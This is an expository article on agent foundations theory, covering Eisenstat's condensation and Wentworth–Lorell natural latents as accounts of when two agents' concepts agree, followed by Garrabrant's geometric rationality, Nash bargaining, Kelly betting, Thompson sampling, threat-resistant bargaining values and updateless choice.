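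Their individual notebooks can still differ. Let the givens again be A = (U, V₁) and B = (U, V₂), where U, V₁ and V₂ are independent fair bits. Alice and Bob must each put U, or a relabelled version of it, in the notebook they use for both A and B. But in the notebook for A alone, Alice might write V₁ while Bob writes whether V₁ equals U. Both arrangements are perfect, because anyone who has U can work out A from either notebook. Without U, no one can learn anything about Alice's notebook for A from Bob's, because V₁ is independent of whether it equals U.

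Goodman's puzzle about "green" and "grue" has the same form. If U is a symbol's number and V₁ is its colour, Alice has recorded colour and Bob has recorded grueness. The conditioned score doesn't distinguish between them, but the simple score does if the colours are uneven. For example, when 90% of symbols are green, colour has an entropy of about 0.47 bits and grueness has 1 bit.

### The bound for imperfect condensations

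Eisenstat's general theorem covers slightly imperfect condensations. Information that Alice keeps in one latent may be spread across several of Bob's neighbouring latents, so the theorem allows some choice in which of his latents to compare with hers.

Let W be one of Alice's latents or a group of them. Choose some sets of givens Q₁ to Qₘ, and let Fᵢ be all the latents that Bob would fetch to answer Qᵢ. Let C be the latents that belong to every Fᵢ. The uncertainty about W that remains once we know C then satisfies

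H(W | C) ≤ H(W | X_Q₁) + … + H(W | X_Qₘ) + D.

The first m terms measure how hard it is to recover Alice's latents from each set of answers. D is a sum of m − 1 terms that measure how much Bob's groups of latents depend on each other beyond what their shared latents explain. Each is a conditional mutual information. The first is between F₁ and F₂ given the latents they share, the next is between those shared latents and F₃ given the latents common to all three, and so on.

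The proof for two sets is short:

1. Once we know C, the remaining uncertainty about W is the part that F₁ would resolve plus the part that it would not.
2. The part that F₁ would not resolve is at most H(W | X_Q₁), because F₁ determines the answers to Q₁.
3. The part that F₁ would resolve is at most the information F₁ shares with F₂ beyond C, plus the uncertainty about W that F₂ leaves. The latter is at most H(W | X_Q₂), because F₂ determines the answers to Q₂.

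If we can read Alice's concept from either of two sets of answers, Bob must have used it to produce both. The two sets share only information that comes from the latents he fetches for both, so those latents must contain the concept. Repeating this argument one set at a time gives the bound for any number of sets.

To get the exact theorem, we let each Qᵢ be a single member of J. In a perfect condensation, any one of these givens determines Alice's concept for J, so the first m terms are zero. Bob's groups depend on each other only through the latents they share, so D is also zero, and C is exactly Bob's concept for J.

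If every conditioned score is within ε bits of its lower bound for both people, no term is larger than ε. For a concept with k givens in J, the total error is at most (2k − 1)ε bits. With ε = 0.1, this is 0.3 bits for two givens but 3.9 bits for twenty. Dividing the twenty into two sets of ten would bring the limit back to 0.3 bits, but C would then also include latents of Bob's that contribute to only a few of the twenty, so the match would be less specific.

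### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell start from two people who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each person explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable. A latent Λ is natural if it satisfies two conditions:

- mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ;
- redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas. We can measure it accurately in any moderately sized region, and once we know it, the exact state of one region gives us almost no information about another some distance away. With more than two parts, a weaker form of redundancy requires only that we can recover Λ after removing any one part.

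The main theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. If Λ satisfies mediation to within ε_med bits and Λ′ satisfies redundancy to within ε_red bits, then for two parts

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

This has the same form as Eisenstat's bound for two sets, and the same argument proves it. So two natural latents for the same parts must determine each other. A natural latent is also the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, because we can calculate it from any other variable that does.

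Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Suppose Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses to explain the connection. Bob could use X₁, because learning X₂ adds no information about X₁ once we know X₁. He could also use X₂, for the same reason. So Alice's latent must be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. If all we know about Bob's latent is that it satisfies mediation, then only a natural latent is sure to be translatable.

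Many pairs of variables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ each determine some common value and are independent once we know it.

### A coin seen through many flips

To illustrate the theorem, Wentworth and Lorell imagine a coin whose bias, its chance of heads, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, then 1,000 more. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. Whether heads or tails won the first batch is nearly redundant, because the same side almost always wins the second. Someone who sees only the second batch is uncertain by 0.058 bits on average about which side won the first, mostly because of coins that are close to fair. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias is uncertain by at most about 0.12 bits on average about which side won.

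Neither variable is a natural latent by the strict definition. The winner fails mediation because a coin that lands heads 900 times in the first batch will probably land heads about as often in the second, which we could not predict from the winner alone. The same objection applies to the suggestion in *$500 Bounty Problem* that the first binary digit of the bias is a natural latent. The bias fails redundancy because 1,000 flips determine it only to within about 0.03.

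The bias does approximately fit Wentworth and Lorell's looser definition, that of a stochastic natural latent. It requires only that once we know one part, the other adds almost no information about the latent. The first 1,000 flips provide about 4.4 bits of information about the bias, and the next 1,000 add about half a bit. Grouping the flips matters because a single flip provides very little information about the bias. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* recommends such grouping because two or three large parts are enough to establish that two people's latents match.

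Under the looser definition, two people's latents need not determine each other, because adding random noise to a stochastic natural latent gives another one. Wentworth and Lorell therefore wanted to prove that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one, which meets the strict definition, also exists with a comparable error.

In a reader's example in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, the temperature determines both whether a mirror fogs up and whether someone has goose pimples. Neither observation reveals the exact temperature, but once we have made one, we learn almost nothing more about it from the other. If both changes happen at about the same temperature, the deterministic latent is whether the temperature is above or below that point.

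Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in August 2025, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step that nobody could repair. A year later, Lorell used language models to find a new proof, which the proof checker Lean has verified. It shows that the total error of the best deterministic latent is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic one. Others have since reduced this factor to 96 and extended the result to more than two parts. The factor cannot be lower than about 1.95.

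A factor of 96 is still too large to help with Carol's coin. The bias has a total error of about 1 bit, half a bit for each batch, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most about 96 bits. But a blank latent has an error of only about 3.9 bits, the amount of information the two batches share. The theorem is useful only when the stochastic latent has a much smaller error.

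The assumption that both people make the same predictions is also hard to relax. Suppose a channel is meant to copy a message of a million random bits. Alice thinks there is a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance that the channel is broken and outputs unrelated bits, and Bob is sure that it is broken. If Bob is right, Alice's predictions are at most 50 bits worse than his, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Yet the whole message is a natural latent for her, with negligible error, while Bob's is blank.

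*The Plan*, a 2025 update on this research, calls natural latents a major foothold but reports that the main focus has shifted to finding the next one.

### How the two theories fit together

We can turn a natural latent into a condensation by writing the latent in a notebook with every tag and writing each given out in full in its own notebook. If the natural latent is exact, the condensation is perfect. Wentworth and Lorell's result that natural latents determine each other is therefore a special case of Eisenstat's theorem.

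In the other direction, if we take all the latents in a perfect condensation that contribute to more than one given, together they form a natural latent in the weaker sense. For example, suppose all three givens contain a bit U, and only the first two also contain a bit W. Any two givens reveal both U and W, but the third alone reveals only U. The pair (U, W) is therefore a natural latent in the weaker sense but not in the stricter one.

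Condensation can represent concepts at several levels because it keeps U and W in separate notebooks with different tags. For example, if points on a map form four clusters in two groups, it can have separate latents for the centre of each cluster, the centre of each group and the shape that all the clusters share. It also has latents for the details specific to each point, which a natural latent leaves out.

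### When no condensation is nearly perfect

Agreement can fail completely when no one can get close to a perfect score. Let A and B be independent fair bits and let C be their exclusive-or. Alice stores A and B in separate notebooks and adds a tag for C to both. Bob stores B and C in separate notebooks and adds a tag for A to both. Each arrangement requires reading one bit more than necessary for exactly one request, which is C for Alice and A for Bob. Both have a notebook with tags for A and C, but Alice's contains the bit A and Bob's contains the bit C, which are independent. The comparison theorem still holds, but with ε = 1 it allows an error of 3 bits for a notebook that contains only one bit.

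When Alice's and Bob's condensations meet Eisenstat's looser condition, almost perfect condensation, how closely their latents correspond depends on whether the condensations are well separated. In *Research directions in condensation*, he calls a condensation well separated if no two of its shared latents have nearly the same tags. If both condensations are well separated, their latents pair off one to one. If only Bob's is, Alice's latents fall into groups, each of which matches one of his. If neither is, a few of Bob's latents still determine each of Alice's, and vice versa. Eisenstat presents these results informally and would like to know how widely they apply.

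His example of the weakest kind of correspondence is a random walk, in which someone repeatedly steps forward or backward at random. The givens are the positions along the way. Alice stores a position near the middle of the walk. Once that position is known, the earlier positions are independent of the later ones. She then divides each half the same way, and so on. Bob does the same but cuts the walk at different times. Their stored positions do not match one to one, but a few of Bob's are enough to determine one of Alice's with reasonable confidence.

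This seems a realistic picture of how people's concepts relate. Two historians may divide a century into different periods, yet each can explain the other's periods using a few of their own. But saying that they can do this is a much weaker claim than saying that they have found the same concepts.

Scenes with detail at many scales cause further trouble. A tree and one of its branches should have separate latents, but if the branch is a large part of the tree, their tags are too similar for the condensation to be well separated. Counting observations can also mislead, because the colours of many points close together give less information about a tree's shape than those of the same number of scattered points.

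### Found or invented

In *Condensation*, Demski reports that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective, because it suggests there is one universally correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat wants to explain what different agents have in common without assuming this. Demski points out that this difference does not show up in the mathematics, since Eisenstat's theorem also picks out one correct set of latents, up to relabelling, when its conditions hold.

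However, the answer is unique only for a particular set of givens, and the theorem gives no basis for ranking one person's questions above another's. Demski notes that agents need to agree only that the givens exist, not on their values, so the readings of scientific instruments might serve as givens. Wentworth and Lorell similarly assume that both people divide the world into the same X₁ and X₂. Both theories therefore explain how agreement about some variables leads to agreement about others, but not where the first agreement comes from.

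The result also depends on the rule for fetching notebooks, which Demski finds hard to justify except by the theorems that follow from it. Justifying a rule by its theorems is respectable, and Shannon did it too, but condensation has not yet had practical success comparable to data compression.

Demski's complaint that the theory ignores how much computation is needed applies to the theorem, which guarantees that a translation exists but not that anyone can find or use it. If Bob scrambles his shared notebook with a reversible cipher, it contains the same information and gets the same score. Alice's concept is still a function of his, but working it out could take her longer than the age of the universe.

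### Condensing strings

Condensation also has a version for particular strings of data instead of random variables. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describes a main program that reproduces the data using a list of other strings. The score for a part of the data is the total length of the strings that the program needs for that part.

Suppose the data is an image of two red squares on a black background. Ideally, one string describes what a red square is and two more describe the individual squares. Reproducing a whole square takes the main program, the general description and the string for that square. Reproducing a single pixel of the square takes the same three, so the score is nearly as good as possible for the square but poor for the pixel.

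A random string in which 70% of the bits are ones causes the same problem here that single flips of a biased coin cause for real notebooks. A good code can store 1,000 such bits in about 881, but storing each bit in its own string takes at least 1,000. The condensation therefore has to either leave out the 70% figure, which saves no space, or store the bits in groups.

In January 2026, Demski suggested two repairs. One is to make each given a block of several bits, though he considers this a blemish because condensation is supposed to avoid lumping data together in this way. The other is to weight symbols differently, so that a symbol with probability p counts as log₂(1/p) bits. A one then counts as about 0.51 bits and a zero as about 1.74, for an average of 0.88, which matches the best code. He was not sure how to work out this version fully.

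Eisenstat has a similar unpublished approach, in which the main string specifies a probability distribution over the other strings and each of those takes log₂(1/p) bits, where p is its probability. This solves the problem in principle but makes examples harder to work out by hand. The simpler version may be good enough in most cases, since most useful concepts take more than one bit to describe.

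### Reading neural networks

Demski proposes two ways of using condensation to understand what machine-learning models compute. Researchers could treat a network's internal activity as the givens and condense it, hoping the latents would be easier to interpret than the raw numbers. Or they could design new models that store information the way a good condensation does. A commenter on his review added that some AI memory systems already store documents with tags, and that the theory might help organise them.

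Another commenter doubted that condensation solves the usual problems with interpretability. Different AI systems may have no common way of organising information, useful proofs about them may be too hard for people to find, and interpretable systems may be unable to compete with uninterpretable ones. Demski replied that the comparison theorem is some evidence of common structure, because it proves that agreement happens under some conditions. He also thought the theory provides a framework for proving things about such structures. He saw at least some hope that interpretable systems could compete, since the theory derives interpretability from a kind of usefulness.

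The reply about common structure is reasonable if networks come close to satisfying the theorem's conditions, but nobody seems to have checked whether they do. Kirchner's experiments with small language models come closest to testing Demski's first proposal, but they used words as the givens instead of the models' activity. They also tested whether the score can recognise good features, not whether condensation can find them.

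## Choice as bargaining

Two people who share all their concepts can still want different things. Suppose Alice and Bob, a married couple, have to move to the same city. Alice cares only about living in Atlanta, and Bob only about living in Boston. If they choose Atlanta with probability p and Boston otherwise, Alice's expected utility is p and Bob's is 1 − p. These add up to 1 whatever p is, so a couple that maximises the sum has no reason to prefer a coin toss to choosing Atlanta outright. But the product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2, so a couple that maximises the product tosses a fair coin.

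A single person can face a similar problem when they are unsure which of two hypotheses is true and each favours a different action. In *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant (2022) groups together several techniques that maximise a weighted product instead of the weighted sum used in standard decision theory. They include Nash bargaining between people, as well as Kelly betting and Thompson sampling, which he interprets as bargaining between one person's possible selves or hypotheses.

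### Nash's solution

In John Nash's 1950 theory, two people can agree on any of a set of outcomes, or on a lottery between them. If they fail to agree, they get fallback utilities d₁ and d₂. Nash bargaining chooses the outcome that maximises (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), among those that leave neither person below the fallback. Nash proved that this is the only rule with four properties:

- Pareto optimality: no available outcome is better for one person and at least as good for the other;
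- scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of someone's utility makes no difference;
- symmetry: if the two people are in identical positions, they gain equally;
- independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing outcomes that the rule did not choose makes no difference, as long as the fallback stays the same.

To see why, rescale the utilities so that the fallback gives both people 0 and the outcome with the largest product gives each of them 1. No available outcome can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, mixing a small chance of it into (1, 1) would give a larger product, because near (1, 1) the product changes by almost the same amount as the sum. The available outcomes therefore all lie in the larger set of utility pairs that add up to 2 or less. This larger set is symmetric, so the first and third properties select (1, 1) from it. By the fourth property,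 removing the unavailable outcomes does not change the choice.

The fourth property is the most disputed, and Alexander Appel, Kosoy's collaborator, calls it baffling. Suppose Alice and Bob can have any utilities that add up to 1, and each gets 0 if they don't agree. Nash bargaining gives each of them 1/2. If we remove every outcome that gives Alice more than 1/2, the answer stays the same, even though Alice no longer has those better outcomes to give up in return for concessions. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead gives both people the same fraction of the most they could get, so after the removal Alice gets 1/3 and Bob gets 2/3.

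### The geometric expectation

If a quantity takes the values x₁, x₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its geometric expectation is

G[x] = exp(p₁ ln x₁ + p₂ ln x₂ + …) = x₁^p₁ × x₂^p₂ × …

For example, if the values 1 and 9 are equally likely, the ordinary expectation is 5 and the geometric expectation is 3. The geometric expectation is 0 if any value with a positive probability is 0.

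Garrabrant's general rule is to take the ordinary expectation within each party and the geometric expectation across parties. For several people with utilities measured from their fallbacks, this means choosing the option that maximises

G_person E_world [U].

With equal weights, this is Nash bargaining. If Alice has weight 3/4 and Bob has 1/4, they maximise p^(3/4) × (1 − p)^(1/4). The derivative of its logarithm is (3/4)/p − (1/4)/(1 − p), which is zero at p = 3/4. Each person therefore gets their favourite city with a probability equal to their weight.

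Garrabrant interprets each person's weight as the probability that someone choosing from behind a veil of ignorance will turn out to be that person. A utilitarian behind the veil maximises the average utility, while an egalitarian, in Garrabrant's sense, maximises the utility of whoever is worst off. Preferences alone do not determine the zero or the unit of anyone's utility, so the utilitarian needs another source for the weights and units, and the egalitarian needs one for the zeros and units. Nash bargaining needs weights and zeros but no units, and Garrabrant considers units the hardest of the three to justify.

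A bad choice of units creates "utility monsters". If Cookie Monster gets a vast number of units of utility from each cookie, a utilitarian should give him nearly everything. If Oscar the Grouch can get only a tiny fraction of a unit from anything, an egalitarian should spend nearly everything on him. Under Nash bargaining, multiplying one person's utilities by a million multiplies the product by a million for every option, so the choice stays the same. Some choice of units always makes the utilitarian and the egalitarian agree, and they then choose the Nash outcome. In the proof of Nash's theorem, these are the units that give both people a utility of 1 at that outcome.

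### Kelly betting

Suppose a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, and someone with $100 can bet on either side at even odds. Betting everything on heads maximises expected wealth, which rises to $120, but leaves nothing if the coin lands tails. Garrabrant instead treats the self who will see heads as the owner of $60 and the self who will see tails as the owner of $40. Each bets all their money on the outcome they will see. The $40 on tails cancels $40 of the $60 on heads, so the person ends up betting $20 on heads.

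This is the same calculation as before. If the first self owns a share p, the person ends up with $200p after heads and $200(1 − p) after tails. The geometric expectation is 200 × p^0.6 × (1 − p)^0.4, which is largest at p = 0.6.

Gamblers call this rule Kelly betting, and usually justify it by its long-run results. Someone who stakes everything on heads ten times in a row has an expected wealth of about $619, but this comes entirely from a 0.6% chance of $102,400. A Kelly bettor who wins six of the ten bets ends up with about $122. Over enough bets, the Kelly bettor will almost certainly be richer than someone who stakes any other fixed fraction.

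The selves can also gain by cooperating. Suppose a winning dollar earns only 95 cents. If the selves still bet $60 on heads and $40 on tails, the person has $117 after heads and $78 after tails. Maximising the geometric expectation means betting about $17.89 on heads and nothing on tails, which still leaves $117 after heads but about $82 after tails.

At even odds, treating several Kelly bettors as one doesn't change the net bet. Suppose a second bettor also has $100 but thinks the chance of heads is only 10%, and so bets $80 on tails. Together, the two stake a net $60 on tails. A third bettor, with $200, thinks the other two are equally likely to be right, and so puts the chance of heads at 35%. This bettor also stakes $60 on tails.

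If the coin lands heads, the first two bettors have $120 and $20, and the third has $140. By Bayes' rule, the third should now consider the first bettor six times as likely to be right as the second, which is also the ratio of their wealth. On the next toss, the first two together stake a net $8 on heads, and so does the third. If everyone had staked everything on the side they considered likelier on the first toss, the first two bettors' stakes would have cancelled out, while the third would have put $200 on tails.

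### Thompson sampling

Garrabrant applies the same idea to an agent that has to learn which actions work. Garrabrant's *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* compares three rules for choosing a lottery q over actions. Let h be a hypothesis, weighted by its current probability, and let m(h) be the best action if h is true. The rules maximise:

- AIXI: E_h E_a [reward], the expected reward of the next action;
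- plurality voting: E_h [q(m(h))], the probability of choosing the action that a random hypothesis favours;
- Thompson sampling: G_h [q(m(h))], the geometric expectation of the same probability.

The first rule takes its name from Hutter's idealised agent but looks only one step ahead.

Suppose that under one hypothesis, with probability 0.6, action A gives a reward of 1 and B gives nothing. Under the other, with probability 0.4, B gives a reward of 3 and A gives nothing. The AIXI rule chooses B, which has an expected reward of 1.2 against 0.6 for A. Plurality voting chooses A. Thompson sampling maximises q(A)^0.6 × q(B)^0.4, where q is the probability of playing each action, so it plays A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. In general, Thompson sampling plays each action with the probability that the action is best.

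Randomising helps the agent learn. Suppose a false hypothesis is right about everything except one harmless action, which it predicts will get the agent eaten by wolves. If this hypothesis starts out probable enough, an agent that follows either of the first two rules never tries the action, so it never discovers the error. Trying random actions at a fixed rate would reveal the error, but the agent would make random mistakes forever.

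Reducing the exploration rate over time does not always work either. If the agent explores with probability 1/n on day n, and the false hypothesis predicts wolves only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the agent explores on an average of just 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 of those days. Garrabrant sketches an argument that Thompson sampling avoids this problem. If the true hypothesis starts with a positive probability, the chance of choosing the best action approaches 1, because the agent explores when its hypotheses disagree and stops when they agree.

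The argument assumes that the agent can survive its mistakes, which may not hold when the mistakes involve wolves. Kosoy's regret bound for an agent that uses a form of Thompson sampling relies on the same assumption.

Thompson sampling can also be too perfectionist. A commenter imagined a suitcase with a six-digit lock, where a correct guess earns 10, a wrong guess earns 1, and passing earns 9. A random guess has an expected reward of about 1.00001, so anyone who cares only about the next reward should pass. But whatever the combination is, guessing it would be better than passing, so Thompson sampling never passes.

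Garrabrant replied that one could bargain between the hypotheses directly, using their expected rewards. This rule would pass if the zero point were set at no reward. But its answer depends on the choice of zero point, whereas Thompson sampling converts everything into probabilities, which have a natural zero.

### Breaking the independence axiom

A couple that tosses a coin between Atlanta and Boston violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. If the two cities are equally good for the couple, the axiom requires any lottery between them to be exactly as good. But the product is 0 for either city and 1/4 for the coin toss. Garrabrant accepts this and rejects the axiom.

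He defends this with a case in which Bob may get a job in California. Suppose the utilities, measured from the couple's fallback, are:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 4 | 10 |

Between Atlanta and Boston, they prefer Boston, since 1 × 4 is more than 3 × 1. Suppose there is an 80% chance that Bob will get the job, in which case they will move to California. If they plan to move to Atlanta otherwise, their expected utilities are 1.4 and 8.2, with a product of 11.48. If they plan on Boston instead, the utilities are 1 and 8.8, with a product of 8.8. They now prefer Atlanta, because Bob already does so well if he gets the job. This violates the independence axiom, under which the chance of moving to California should not reverse their preference between the other two cities.

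This seems to leave the couple open to exploitation. They plan to move to Atlanta if Bob doesn't get the job. When he doesn't, someone offers to let them move to Boston instead for a penny. If they compare only the two cities, they will pay to undo their plan. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse, because they still take into account the possible world in which Bob got the job. They are updateless, meaning they follow the policy they would have chosen before they learned the result, as does a person who pays in the counterfactual mugging.

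Critics of this example answered that Bob still wants to live in Boston and is only keeping a promise. They also pointed out that the couple could do better with insurance, under which Bob compensates Alice for moving to Boston. Garrabrant agrees that people who can transfer utility at a fixed rate should maximise the sum of their utilities and compensate each other afterwards, but he assumes that no payment could make up for a decision this big. The case against the axiom is therefore strongest when the parties can't compensate each other, as the possible selves of one person usually can't.

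We can also restore the axiom by describing the outcomes in more detail. "Atlanta after a fair toss" could have utility 1 for the couple and "Atlanta without a toss" utility 0, and Boston could be treated the same way. The coin toss then has an expected utility of 1, which the axiom allows. In the same way, the couple can prefer Atlanta to Boston if they have just missed a chance of California, and Boston to Atlanta if they never had one. A commenter thought this was a much more natural way to combine two people's preferences.

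This works, but it greatly weakens the axiom. If an outcome can include the lottery that led to it, almost any pattern of choices is consistent with maximising some expected utility. The question is then which differences between outcomes a reasonable couple may care about, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not settle that.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding utilities is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Appel, writing as Diffractor, summarises it in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*. If a group's utility function U never ranks x below y when every member considers x at least as good as y, then U must have the form b + a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + …, where U₁, U₂, … are the members' utility functions and no weight aᵢ is negative.

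The theorem assumes that the members and the group all maximise expected utility. The group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, so its utility depends only on theirs. Because the group maximises expected utility, its utility must be an affine function of the members' utilities, just as Kosoy's rewards are affine functions of instrumental states.

The product is not affine, since it is 0 for each city but 1/4 for the coin toss. It respects unanimity, because it never falls when everyone gains. It violates only one of Harsanyi's assumptions, that the group satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. So for anyone who has already rejected independence, his theorem is not a separate objection to the product. One commenter preferred to call Nash bargaining a procedure for making group decisions, because a group that follows it does not have preferences in the usual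 sense. Garrabrant asked why Bob should be able to have preferences if the couple cannot.

*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) points out that summing utilities favours minorities with strong opinions and requires comparisons between groups' utilities that are hard to justify. Maximising a sum can also make cooperation unattractive. In an example by Wei Dai, one AI wants to turn at least 60% of the universe into paperclips and another wants to do the same with staples. If they merge into an AI that maximises the sum of their utilities, it will pursue whichever goal is even slightly more likely to succeed, so the AI with the other goal has no reason to agree. They could solve this by tossing a coin to choose one goal and then building an AI to pursue it.

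The two approaches are related. At the Nash outcome, a small change moves the product of gains in the same direction as a weighted sum in which each person's weight is 1 divided by their gain. Alice and Bob could therefore bargain once, record weights of 1/1.4 and 1/8.2, and maximise the weighted sum from then on. With these weights, they would still choose Atlanta after Bob failed to get the job. But these weights depend on what Alice and Bob expected when they bargained, while the weights in Harsanyi's theorem are fixed.

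The weights also shift over time if the parties have different beliefs. Demski argues for this in *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!*, using a theorem by Andrew Critch. Suppose two people agree to maximise w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂], where each expectation uses that person's own probabilities. After they observe an event, the plan gives each person a weight of wᵢ times the probability that person assigned to the event. If they start with equal weights and assign heads probabilities of 60% and 10%, their weights after heads are in the ratio 6 to 1. The two Kelly bettors had wealth in the same ratio after the same toss.

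### The zero point

Nash bargaining depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree. Suppose Alice gains 2 and Bob gains 9 from one deal, while she gains 4 and he gains 5 from another. The products of their gains are 18 and 20, so they choose the second deal. If disagreement were 10 units worse for Alice, her gains would be 12 and 14, the products would be 108 and 70, and they would choose the first deal. Alice gets a worse deal because she has more to lose from disagreement. This may describe well how people bargain, but it is less attractive as a standard of fairness.

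In Kelly betting, the natural zero is having no money. Many other choices have no natural zero, and Garrabrant lists the question of where zeros come from among the theory's flaws. He suggests a default world that would give nobody a negative utility. Even with money, we have to decide what to multiply. If someone's utility is already roughly the logarithm of their wealth, multiplying the utilities of their possible selves makes them far more cautious than a Kelly bettor.

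A fallback that depends on what people could do to each other gives them a reason to make threats. Appel discusses this problem for the cooperation–competition (CoCo) value, a rule for people who can pay each other. In the standard example, Alice and Bob sell hot dogs at a beach or an airport. Their profits in dollars, with Bob's first, are:

| | Alice at beach | Alice at airport |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at beach | 50, 100 | 100, 100 |
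| Bob at airport | 50, 200 | 25, 50 |

Alice and Bob earn the most in total, $250, if Alice takes the beach and Bob takes the airport. To decide how to share it, they imagine a contest in which each tries to maximise their own profit minus the other's. In that contest, both would go to the beach, and Alice would earn $50 more than Bob. They split the $250 to keep this difference, so Alice gets $150 and Bob gets $100.

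Appel's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* explains that this rule rewards people for inventing ways to hurt each other. If Bob finds a way to cost Alice $1,000 at no cost to himself, he can demand $500 for not using it. Appel proposes using an equilibrium as the fallback instead, meaning a pair of strategies where neither person would gain by changing their own. Bob would not carry out a threat made only to improve his bargaining position.

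One difficulty with this proposal, which Appel acknowledges, is that the hot dog example has several equilibria, because neither person has a reason to move unless both are at the airport. An equal split of the remaining gains gives Bob $50, $100 or $125, depending on which equilibrium we choose as the fallback. A commenter also objected that someone who chooses policies in advance might carry out a threat, so we can't dismiss it just because carrying it out would leave them worse off at the time.

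Appel later proposed the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value, which is calculated as if the two people moved in a random order. If Alice goes first, she takes the beach. Bob can then earn at most $50, so she pays him just enough to leave him with $50 and keeps $200. If Bob goes first, he takes the beach and can secure $100, which leaves $150 for Alice. Averaging the two orders gives Alice $175 and Bob $75. Being able to destroy $1,000 of Alice's profit for free doesn't help Bob, because doing so would reduce the total by as much as it reduces what he has to leave her, but some conditional threats still work.

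With three or more people, some of them may do better by leaving together. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, subtract each person's fallback from their payoff, as Nash did, but require the agreement to give every group at least what it could get on its own. Suppose three people who would get nothing alone are dividing $120. They take $40 each. If two of them could get $70 without the third, the split stays the same, because they already get $80 together. If the two could get $100, they take $50 each and the third gets $20.

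### Where one party ends and the next begins

Garrabrant's rule treats uncertainty within a party differently from uncertainty between parties. Garrabrant calls the dividing line the "AM–GM boundary", after the arithmetic and geometric means. Suppose Carol, who wants to live in Chicago, has to move with Alice and Bob. If all three are separate parties with equal weights, each gets their favourite city with probability 1/3. If Bob and Carol count as a single party with weight 2/3, that party gets one of its two cities with probability 2/3. However this probability is divided between Boston and Chicago, the party's total utility is the same, so Carol may get no chance of Chicago.

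In Garrabrant's terms, the members of a party may "exploit" one another to increase the total. If the parties are too large, utility monsters become a problem again, and an agent that treats all its hypotheses as one party may never try the action it associates with wolves. If the parties are too small, the agent spreads its choices over many aims and doesn't maximise anything. Garrabrant thinks the right boundary depends on context. Two commenters suggested that a party should consist of people or aims with some common currency, so that one member's gain can make up for another's loss. This is a sensible test, but it requires the comparisons of utility that Nash bargaining was supposed to avoid.

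Kelly bettors can merge at even odds without changing the total bet, and Garrabrant hoped that this would make boundaries matter less. But in Nash bargaining, grouping people into teams can change the outcome. Suppose two teams of two people each score a deal by the product of their members' gains. One deal gives the teams scores of 5 and 5, and another gives them 3 and 8. If all four people bargain together, they choose the first deal, because 5 × 5 is more than 3 × 8. Now suppose the teams bargain with each other instead, and that without a deal the first team would score 0 and the second would score 4. The teams multiply their gains over having no deal, which gives 5 × 1 for the first deal and 3 × 4 for the second, so they choose the second.

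It is also unclear whether an agent could be made entirely of bargaining parts, down to the simplest ones. The simplest possible part might just count something, such as coconuts, and favour having more. Other goals need a balance, which we can get by multiplying two opposing scores. For example, if T is a person's temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, T × (197.2 − T) is largest at the healthy temperature of 98.6. But outside the range from 0 to 197.2, one of the scores is negative and the bargaining no longer works. The theory also doesn't specify what each part would know about the world or which actions it would control.

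### When few bets remain

The long-run argument for Kelly betting loses its force if only a few bets are left. Exploration also becomes less useful near the end, because the agent has little time to use what it learns. Garrabrant raises this objection himself and replies that there are good reasons to Kelly bet even once. The first is that the self who will see tails has a claim on part of the money however many bets remain. He adds that people have more practice with such cautious strategies and should hesitate to abandon them in the last round. The first reason depends on the claim that possible selves own shares of a person's wealth, which someone who maximises expected value will deny.

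Someone who maximises the product also has little reason for caution when they control only a small part of what they care about. Suppose a donor wants to maximise the geometric expectation of a charity's wealth. The charity has $1 billion, and the donor has $100 to bet on the coin with a 60% chance of heads. The best stake for the charity as a whole would be about $200 million, so the donor should bet all $100. Garrabrant answers that many donors reason alike, so each in effect chooses for all of them. This answer works only if their bets would win or lose together.

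### Updateless choice between possible observers

The couple's refusal to switch to Boston is an example of updateless choice, which can be treated as a bargaining problem. An agent following updateless decision theory (UDT) chooses a whole policy by its expected utility under the agent's initial probabilities, however much the agent learns later. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes attempts to keep UDT's advantages while allowing some of these probabilities to change.

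In *Geometric UDT*, Demski (2025) considers an AI that does not know whether people value puppies or rainbows. The two hypotheses are equally likely, and the AI will soon find out which is true. Filling the universe with puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows. Any other outcome is worth nothing.

It matters whether people's values extend to what would have happened if the other hypothesis had been true. Demski calls hypotheses with such values "nosy neighbors". The expected utilities of the four possible policies are:

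| Policy | Values cover only the actual world | Values cover both possible worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what they do not value | 0 | 95 |

In the first case, UDT learns what people value and acts on it. In the second, it makes rainbows regardless of what it learns, because rainbows are worth slightly more.

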